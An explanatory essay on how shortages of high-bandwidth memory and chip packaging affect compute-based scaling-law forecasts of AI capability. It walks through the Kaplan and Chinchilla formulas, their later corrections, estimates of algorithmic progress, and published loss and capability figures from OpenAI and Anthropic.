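# Scaling-law forecasts of AI capability when memory and packaging, not computing power, limit AI hardware

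## Compute, memory and packaging: the basics

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a language model's performance from its size, its training data or its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Researchers who forecast AI capability rely heavily on these formulas. They estimate how much compute companies used to train past models, project how much they will use for future ones, and calculate from that how much better the future models should be.

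Since late 2024, though, packaging and memory have mostly been in shorter supply than the processors that perform the operations. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025 was advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip's processor to its memory. During 2025 the bottleneck moved to memory. SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, warned in October 2026 that the shortage could persist through 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). If memory and packaging now determine how many AI chips exist and how well they run, forecasts based on computing power may be measuring the wrong thing.

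Counting operations can mislead in either direction. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li estimated for Epoch AI how much work the available chips could do running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold, so counting operations would have underestimated the growth. Forecasts that ignore memory may therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

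### Training, inference and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, and some have more than a trillion. A model processes text in short pieces called tokens, each often a word or part of one.

Training sets the model's parameters. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3, and raising that probability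 to one in two lowers the loss to about 0.7.

Inference is the use of the trained model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model processes a user's input and generates a reply one token at a time. Training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from its own attempts at tasks and has to run inference to produce them.

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. One multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The amount of work in a computation is measured in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

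### Inside a B300

Nvidia's B300 (also called Blackwell Ultra), for example, has three main parts: logic dies, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins them.

A logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The B300 has two, each about as large as a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure, according to Nvidia's *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025). A link between the dies carries 10 terabytes per second, which lets software treat the pair as one processor. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes these dies and nearly all other leading AI logic dies. It prints many at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon typically 300 mm across, as the policy think tank IAPS explains in its guide *How AI Chips Are Made*.

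Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the B300's logic dies. To make HBM, manufacturers stack dies of ordinary computer memory (DRAM) and run vertical wires through the silicon to carry power and data. Each stack has twelve dies of 3 gigabytes (GB) each, so the 96 dies hold 288 GB in total. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM, which is now the most expensive part of an AI chip.

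HBM is fast because it has many wires, not because each wire is fast. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in the industry analysis *Scaling the Memory Wall*, put the count at over a thousand between the processor and each stack. Stacking the layers reliably is hard. By the analysis's simplified arithmetic, a manufacturer that bonds each layer correctly 99% of the time still loses more than one in ten twelve-layer stacks. Chip designers also have limited room for stacks, because HBM has to sit right against the edge of the logic die and other connections take up two of the four edges.

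A thousand wires per stack is far too dense for a circuit board or for the ordinary base under a chip, so TSMC places the logic dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring. Epoch AI describes the interposer as silicon, though Patel and colleagues note that organic versions exist. TSMC's process is called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, after the order of assembly. Chips go onto a wafer of interposers, the wafer is cut into pieces, and each piece goes onto a substrate that connects to the circuit board.

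The memory companies ship their HBM stacks to TSMC, which assembles them with the logic dies. Two finished logic dies stay in inventory until there is HBM to go with them, and both the dies and the HBM stay there until a CoWoS line has room to package them.

### Capacity, bandwidth and supply

"Not enough memory" can mean too little capacity, bandwidth or supply. Capacity is how many bytes a chip's memory holds (288 GB for the B300). Bandwidth is how many bytes per second move between that memory and the arithmetic units (8 terabytes per second, or TB/s, for the B300). Supply is how much HBM manufacturers produce in total for all chips. A chip can have ample capacity but too little bandwidth, and a company whose chips have ample amounts of both can still be unable to buy more of them if HBM supply is short.

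Nvidia's published figures for four of its chips show that these quantities do not change in proportion to one another. The arithmetic column gives speed on 8-bit numbers in petaFLOP/s (10^15 operations per second).

| Chip | Peak arithmetic (petaFLOP/s) | Memory capacity (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 | 2 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 2 | 141 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 5 | 192 | 8 |
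| B300 | 5 | 288 | 8 |

The H100 and H200 offer the cleanest available comparison of memory's effect on performance, because they contain the same logic die and can perform the same number of operations per second. The think tank IFP explains that the H200 performs better at inference because it has six stacks of HBM to the H100's five, and its HBM is more advanced.

The B300 has 50% more memory than the B200 but the same memory bandwidth, so reading all of its memory takes 36 milliseconds instead of 24. This matters for any job that must read the full memory repeatedly, as inference often does.

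Epoch AI's older study *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that chips' arithmetic speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took around four years to double. Engineers call this the memory wall. The chips in the table don't fit that pattern very well. From the H100 to the B300, 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.5-fold, bandwidth 2.4-fold and capacity 3.6-fold. Arithmetic does grow faster than memory if the B300 uses 4-bit numbers, on which it can do 15 petaFLOP/s, but each number then takes up half as much space as an 8-bit one. Whether arithmetic is growing faster than memory therefore depends on the number format and the years compared.

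Epoch AI estimated the supply of memory bandwidth by multiplying the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of each. The total across the five largest chip designers was 68 to 75 million TB/s, growing by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. Memory can be in shortage even while supply grows this fast, because "shortage" here means that buyers want more than manufacturers can make.

People who model inference already treat these quantities separately. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) characterises hardware by its arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay when chips synchronise. In *Inference Performance Index*, Li (2026) added memory and communication between chips to the usual FLOP/s comparison. Forecasts that start from training compute generally use only arithmetic speed.

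### How chips add up to training compute

The training compute of a model follows from four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of the peak achieved × time

This is true by definition, so nobody can dispute the formula, only the numbers that go into it. Two of them need some care.

Peak FLOP/s depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the rough rule that halving the precision doubles the speed, and adds that developers have already taken most of the easy gains, as common formats have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Datasheets often also list a "sparse" peak, which is twice the ordinary "dense" one but applies only when many of the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern. A forecaster who switches from one kind of peak to another can therefore double their estimate of the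 world's computing power even though the hardware hasn't changed.

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that hardware achieves in practice, is always below 100%. Datasheets list the speed hardware could reach under ideal conditions, and *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on forecasting, gives this as a caveat to using FLOP/s as a measure. Real programs wait for data, for other chips and for failed machines to restart.

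At 40% of their peak of 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, 10,000 B300s running for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, would perform 10^4 × 5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 10^7, or 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The 40% is an assumption chosen for round numbers, not a measurement.

### How scarce memory can matter

That formula doesn't include memory, but limited memory can still change the outcome in three ways: companies build fewer chips, the chips they have run further below their peak performance, or developers have to change the shape of their models.

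The simplest effect of a memory shortage is fewer chips. Ten thousand B300s need 80,000 stacks of HBM. If the buyer can get only 60,000 stacks, TSMC can finish 7,500 chips, and the same four months of training yield 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. More logic dies would not help, because HBM is what economists call the binding constraint, the input whose scarcity sets total output. For a single training run, the shortage may only cause a delay, since the buyer can train for a third longer and reach the original total about 39 days late.

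Forecasters are also most likely to have accounted for this route already. If they project compute from chip sales, their data already exclude chips that weren't built for lack of memory. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, through both the packaging and the memory bottlenecks. Growth was faster in 2023. The sales data can't show how fast growth would have been with unlimited HBM, and the trend may not continue over the next few years. More memory might not allow many more chips to be built, either. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported that TSMC's most advanced logic production and its packaging were both in short supply by the third quarter of 2026.

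Chips can also sit partly idle when bandwidth is too low, because their arithmetic units finish their work before the next data arrives. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* tells customers to check for this, since either memory bandwidth or computing speed can limit a chip's performance. In the example, if utilisation drops from 40% to 30%, the 10,000 chips produce 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the same loss as having 2,500 fewer chips. Sales figures would not show this loss, so a forecaster who assumes constant utilisation would miss it.

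How long a chip sits idle waiting for data depends on how many operations a program performs on each byte it fetches. Large training runs usually perform many. Inference performs far fewer while generating text, because the model must reread its parameters and its stored record of the conversation for every new token. Patel and colleagues conclude that memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, limits most inference. Idle chips are therefore a much bigger concern in inference than in the initial training on text, with reinforcement learning somewhere in between.

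The remaining route is a change in the shape of the model, which the formula doesn't include. At one byte per parameter, a B300 could hold at most 288 billion parameters, with no room left for anything else. Storing a trillion-parameter model therefore takes at least four B300s, and training it takes considerably more memory per parameter. Developers design models around such limits. Patel and colleagues argue that models grow to fill whatever HBM is available. They say that when chips went from 80 GB to 192 GB, developers soon used up the space on more parameters and longer inputs, and dropped some of their memory-saving tricks. This is an observation from industry analysts, not a controlled result, but it fits developers' incentives.

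If HBM became scarce enough, developers would have to use smaller models, train for longer on more text, or lower the precision. They could still use the full 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but their models might have a higher loss than compute-based forecasts predict, because those forecasts usually assume that developers are free to choose the model size that gives the lowest loss for their compute. The size of the difference would depend on how steeply loss rises when a model is smaller or larger than that.

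## How scaling laws relate compute to loss

To measure how much the wrong model size raises loss, researchers train hundreds of small models and fit a curve to their losses. Two such studies, from OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022, guided how developers sized their models, but their recommendations conflicted.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. With the best model size for each compute budget, loss followed a power law in training compute C. It fell as C^−0.050, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 11%.

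Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power of 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 reflects this advice. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

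Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and reached a different answer. They estimated the exponent relating optimal model size to compute in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and training tokens should grow about equally as compute increases. To test this, they used the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) to train a model a quarter of the size on 1.4 trillion tokens. This model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

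The learning-rate schedule explains little of the gap between Kaplan's result and Hoffmann's, although Hoffmann and colleagues suspected it was the cause. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. It normally decays over a run, and Kaplan's team had used the same decay schedule for runs of every length. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent started at 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the arithmetic in the model's last layer, and to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up at the start of training. Fixing the decay schedule lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other optimiser settings for each model size brought it to 0.50, even without any decay.

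In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) started from the Chinchilla law, left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, as Kaplan's team had, and looked only at small models. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78.

Both explanations involve mistakes that matter most in small models. The uncounted last layer, for example, made up most of the arithmetic in Porian's smallest models but only about a tenth in the largest. Such an error changes the slope of the fitted line, so the prediction error grows the further someone extends the line. GPT-3 was far outside the range of models Kaplan's team had trained.

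### The Chinchilla formula

The law that most forecasters and developers now start from is the one Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on a finite amount of text. Researchers fit E and the positive constants A, B, α and β to data. L − E is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

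Kaplan's power law for compute had no term for irreducible loss (E), so it predicted that loss would keep falling toward zero as compute grew. Kaplan and colleagues knew this could not continue, and calculated that their equations would contradict each other at roughly 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

A rule of thumb from Kaplan's paper, C ≈ 6ND, relates training compute (C) to the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). For each token, making a prediction takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

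For a fixed budget C, then, a bigger model means less text: D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula leaves N as the only choice:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

Loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, a slightly bigger model would reduce the model-size term by exactly as much as the lost text would increase the data term. Solving for N and D gives the compute-optimal split:

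N* = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D* = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and parameters and text grow at the same rate. Putting N* back into A/N^α, and D* into B/D^β, shows that both terms shrink at the same rate, so

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) noticed that the constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla and their two other estimates agreed with that figure. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours and positions of dots in one of the Hoffmann paper's figures, then refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and rounding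 β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. The published error bars were also far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that error bars that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Their corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The compute exponent, αβ/(α + β), is therefore 0.178. Since 10^−0.178 is 0.66, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. The unrounded original constants give a reduction of 30%.

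With the corrected constants, the optimal models look like this:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 × 10^24 | 137 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.126 | 1.943 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 445 billion | 7.5 trillion | 0.084 | 1.901 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.45 trillion | 23 trillion | 0.055 | 1.873 |
| 2 × 10^27 | 4.7 trillion | 71 trillion | 0.037 | 1.854 |

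The third row is the budget of the 10,000 B300s in the earlier example. Going from there to the fourth row removes a third of the reducible loss but only 1% of the total. The formula can't show whether a 1% lower loss makes a model noticeably more capable.

These figures are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a standard error of 0.03 for E, which is more than half the reducible loss in the third row. They also found that at 10^26 FLOP or more, their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The third row extrapolates to more than 60,000 times the compute of Hoffmann and colleagues' largest fixed-budget experiments, which used 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

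### How well the fits hold up

Later work on the Chinchilla data mostly supports the basic result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found three possible interpretations of the original models' parameter counts, differing by up to 15.2%. The 20-to-1 ratio held under all three. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refitted the same runs and found that optimal model size grows as C^0.51 and the optimal amount of text as C^0.49. A compute exponent of one sixth fitted well, which would mean that ten times the compute removes 32% of the reducible loss. This refit checks the original fitting but is not an independent replication. New training runs in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) showed that, with rigorous tuning, scaling laws hold even for models with a few million parameters, though extrapolating from them requires care.

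Most problems with scaling laws arise in extrapolation. *Meta Models* (2026) includes an unusually clean test of this, using 88 runs called Delphi that the open-source Marin community trained with a single recipe. The paper fits formulas to the 81 smaller runs and predicts the loss of the seven larger ones, the biggest of which used 333 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The plain Chinchilla formula missed by 0.149 on average, more than the whole reducible loss in any row of the table above (though Delphi measured loss on different text). The Delphi team's own earlier forecast missed by only 0.018, so loss at the larger scale was predictable, even though a routine fit of the standard formula didn't predict it.

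Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, explain that a routine fit can go so wrong because very different sets of constants can match the small runs about equally well and then diverge at larger scales. In four real collections of runs, including Delphi, they looked for alternative constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard method. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. But on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

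The floor E is a large part of the problem, because the small runs are all well above it. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the fitted compute exponent ranged from 0.048 to 0.074 depending on the assumed floor. The choice of runs matters too. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla data and got an exponent for optimal model size of 0.67 from the smaller models, 0.56 after trimming those runs, and 0.48 from the full sample. The 0.67 figure is closer to Kaplan's advice than to Chinchilla's. Loss is easier to predict than the best model size, and the trimmed fit still predicted the loss of the larger models to within 1.3% on average.

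Loss changes slowly near the best model size, so a large error in estimating that size can waste little compute. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a popular shortcut that fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget. On Meta's published data for Llama 3, whose largest model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the shortcut overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. Training at the wrong size would have wasted only 6.5% of the compute.

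The formula may also be slightly wrong. It adds separate terms for model size and data, so the benefit of more text doesn't depend on the size of the model. *Skaling* (2026) adds an interaction between the two terms. On one large grid of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was 0.8% inside the range of the fit and 2.5% far outside it. When the formula was fitted to only an L-shaped part of the grid, its error far outside the range rose to 9.8%, compared with 1.6% for the version with the interaction. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, which seems right. Companies that run their own experiments close to the scale they care about can predict loss well, but an outsider who extends the 2022 curve to 2027 budgets will get a much less reliable prediction.

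### When the text runs out

All of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs used less than one full pass through their data, so every token was new to the model. As *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out, the formula predicts the same loss for ten trillion new tokens as for one trillion tokens read ten times. In practice, each repetition helps less than the last, so the formula predicts too low a loss once developers run short of text. The training run in the table's last row needs 71 trillion tokens.

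Developers can partly compensate for limited data with more compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) observes that compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text. Its experiments combined repeated data, stronger regularisation (which discourages a model from memorising its training text), larger models, and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. This combination reached the same loss as the baseline with 5.17 times less data. The experiments used only 200 million tokens, about a hundred-thousandth of what the table's third row requires, and the claim that the gain persists at larger scales is an extrapolation from a scaling law. Scarce memory would also make the method harder to use, because it favours larger models. However, the experiments compressed an ensemble into a model one-eighth its size that kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit.

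### What a memory shortage can change

The Chinchilla formula describes one way of training models, with the architecture, data quality, numerical precision and training method held fixed. Changing any of these can change the formula's constants. Czech and colleagues list eleven kinds of proposed extension, including terms for precision and for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. The formula has no terms for chips, memory or dates. It covers only the initial training on text, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and the compute a model uses when answering.

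Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the compute term C is best understood as "logical compute", the calculations that training a model requires, however the hardware carries them out. Efficiency separately determines how much time, power and equipment those calculations take. A chip that spends half its time waiting for memory takes twice as long to do the same logical compute as one that never waits, but the model has the same loss.

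A memory shortage can therefore easily make a forecast wrong without showing that the scaling law is false, because the forecast also depends on how much compute developers will have by a certain date. In the earlier example, a shortage of HBM cut a training run from 2 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A forecaster who expected the full budget would have predicted a loss of 1.873. If the model's loss were 1.876 instead, the forecast would be wrong even though the law was exactly right. To refute the law, someone would have to train a model of known size on a known amount of text, using the same methods, and get a loss clearly different from the one the law predicts. Likewise, even if a scaling law passes every test, those results don't support a forecast of how many chips TSMC will package.

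In this example, losing a quarter of the compute raises the reducible loss by about 5%. That is small compared with the differences Mlodozeniec and Frei found between equally good fits. The shortage still does harm despite this uncertainty, because less compute means a higher loss on any of the fitted curves.

The shortage can also take away the free choice of N, on which the derivation of the optimal split depends. The corrected constants give the cost of spending 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a smaller model and more text:

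| Model size | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Equivalent cut in compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimal | 1.45 trillion | 23 trillion | 0.055 | none |
| Half | 720 billion | 46 trillion | 0.057 | 16% |
| A quarter | 360 billion | 92 trillion | 0.062 | 48% |
| A tenth | 145 billion | 230 trillion | 0.075 | 82% |

Halving the model from its optimal size wastes little compute, but cutting it to a quarter wastes almost half. The smaller models also need far more text, and the table's figures apply only if all of it is new. A developer short of both memory and text would do worse than the table shows.

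Predicting the loss of unusually small models requires training runs with varied ratios of tokens to parameters. If every run in a fit uses 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together, and it is hard to tell which of them reduced the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested fits made at a single ratio on models with other ratios, and the Chinchilla formula explained on average only 78% of the variation in their loss. Hoffmann and colleagues varied the ratio, so their data are better suited to such predictions than data from runs along the optimal line would be.

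Many developers already choose models smaller than the optimum. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers often train small models for much longer because they are cheaper to run. A limit on size might not affect those models. Czech and colleagues note that the largest models in leading families are still often close to the optimum, and a limit would hurt these most. Kaplan and colleagues observed in 2020 that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than was efficient "because of hardware constraints".

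## How compute growth is turned into a capability forecast

A scaling law covers only one step in a forecast of what AI will be able to do in, say, 2028. The full chain of inference is:

spending and chip efficiency → compute → effective compute → loss → benchmark scores → real-world ability

Few forecasters work through every step. Some stop at effective compute, and others skip most steps by extending a trend in measured ability.

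### From spending to effective compute

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, uses three growth rates for the early steps. The compute a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. The product of these two rates is 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold annual growth in the compute of the largest training runs. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. The product of all three rates is 11.25, rounded down to ten in the report.

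That product is the growth rate of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. A training run of 10^26 FLOP that uses algorithms four times as efficient as those at the reference date counts as 4 × 10^26 FLOP. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would be ten billion times larger after a decade.

The step from spending to compute is the best supported in the chain because analysts can count chips and dollars, but past growth rates may not continue. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Using 2.5 instead of 3.75 lowers the growth in effective compute from 11.25-fold to 7.5-fold a year. Keeping 3.75 but raising the figure for algorithms from three to six, as a newer estimate would, gives 22.5-fold a year. Disagreement about algorithms therefore changes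 the forecast more than the recent slower growth in chip sales does.

### Estimating algorithmic progress

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute needed to reach the same capability. Researchers can't observe this reduction directly, so they have to infer it by comparing models from different years, which usually differ in compute as well.

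One method starts from the Chinchilla formula and treats better algorithms as if they were extra parameters (N) and extra training tokens (D). It multiplies N and D by factors that grow each year, and fits the growth rates to the losses of older and newer models. If a year's progress makes each parameter and each token worth 1.73 times as much, a developer can reach the same loss with N and D each divided by 1.73. Training compute is about 6ND, so this takes a third of the compute, which is the threefold annual gain in the product above.

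Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses benchmark scores instead of loss. It puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that even models tested on different benchmarks can be compared, and then estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls. Genewein and colleagues give the result as about a sixfold reduction per year.

Other estimates are far from both figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold progress a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025. It drew a line through the models that had reached each capability level with the least compute so far. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any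 later model of similar ability looks like a huge advance. The objection seems right if the aim is to measure how fast the most efficient algorithms are improving.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, better text raised efficiency 12-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. The tests were easy, mostly multiple-choice questions, and a 10^26 FLOP run would use ten million times as much compute as these runs did.

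Some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments in which the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM, an older architecture, at 10^15 FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. If compute had not grown, the transformer would have improved efficiency much less. Multiplying compute growth by algorithmic progress, as though the two were independent, therefore understates how much a hardware slowdown would reduce progress.

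It is unclear how much this hides. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that such algorithms probably have only a small effect on the case for AI improving itself without extra hardware. Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic gains every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. Davidson made up the numbers for illustration and asks companies to publish real ones.

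Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that 60% to 80% of AI progress comes from algorithmic progress, but lists compute for experiments as an input to algorithmic progress.

An outsider can also mistake software improvements for growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard to keep utilisation steady as chips get faster. An outsider sees unchanged utilisation and bigger training runs, and attributes the whole gain to compute. They would count software that stops a chip from waiting for memory in the same way.

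### Anthropic's training runs

Jared Kaplan led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the last few years. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese press report on the disclosure. Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

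That is not many chips. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 B300s would perform 10^26 FLOP in a little under four months.

Anthropic knows how much compute it used for its own models, so this is better evidence than the outside estimates, which McCandlish says are often too high. But the company also has an interest in this claim, because several American laws use 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for extra safety measures, and Anthropic argues that compute alone is a poor guide to capability.

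Despite this statement, a chip shortage could do harm. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it. A company's total compute is probably a better quantity for forecasters to track than the largest training run alone.

### From effective compute to loss

Scaling laws provide most of the evidence for the step from effective compute to loss. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, tenfold annual growth in effective compute should cut reducible loss by about a third each year.

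In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase, measured after pretraining (their initial training on text). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) is an analysis of these figures written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

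The slow period doesn't fit tenfold annual growth in compute very well. OpenAI's lowest published loss is 0.732, for a model it has not released, so at least 0.17 of the 0.904 it recorded for GPT-4o was reducible. If the Chinchilla exponent applies to this code, three years of compute growing tenfold a year should remove about 70% of that, or 0.12. At the slow period's rate of 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by only 0.07 in three years.

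OpenAI may not have put its growing compute into pretraining. gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, neither the slow stretch nor the fast one reflects the industry's underlying rate. The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set is small and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the curve. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, but doubts it himself.

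### From loss to benchmark scores

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Because models soon get nearly everything right on any one of them, Epoch AI combines many into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a similar index of maths tests shows how such a scale works. The chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is

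1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, so a straight line on this scale means exponential growth in the odds.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI. These are some of the figures 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts:

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
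|---|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable. Within each company, large drops in loss go with large gains in ability. But GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, while their scores differ by 22 points, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a worse score. As Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. That stage begins after developers measure pretraining loss.

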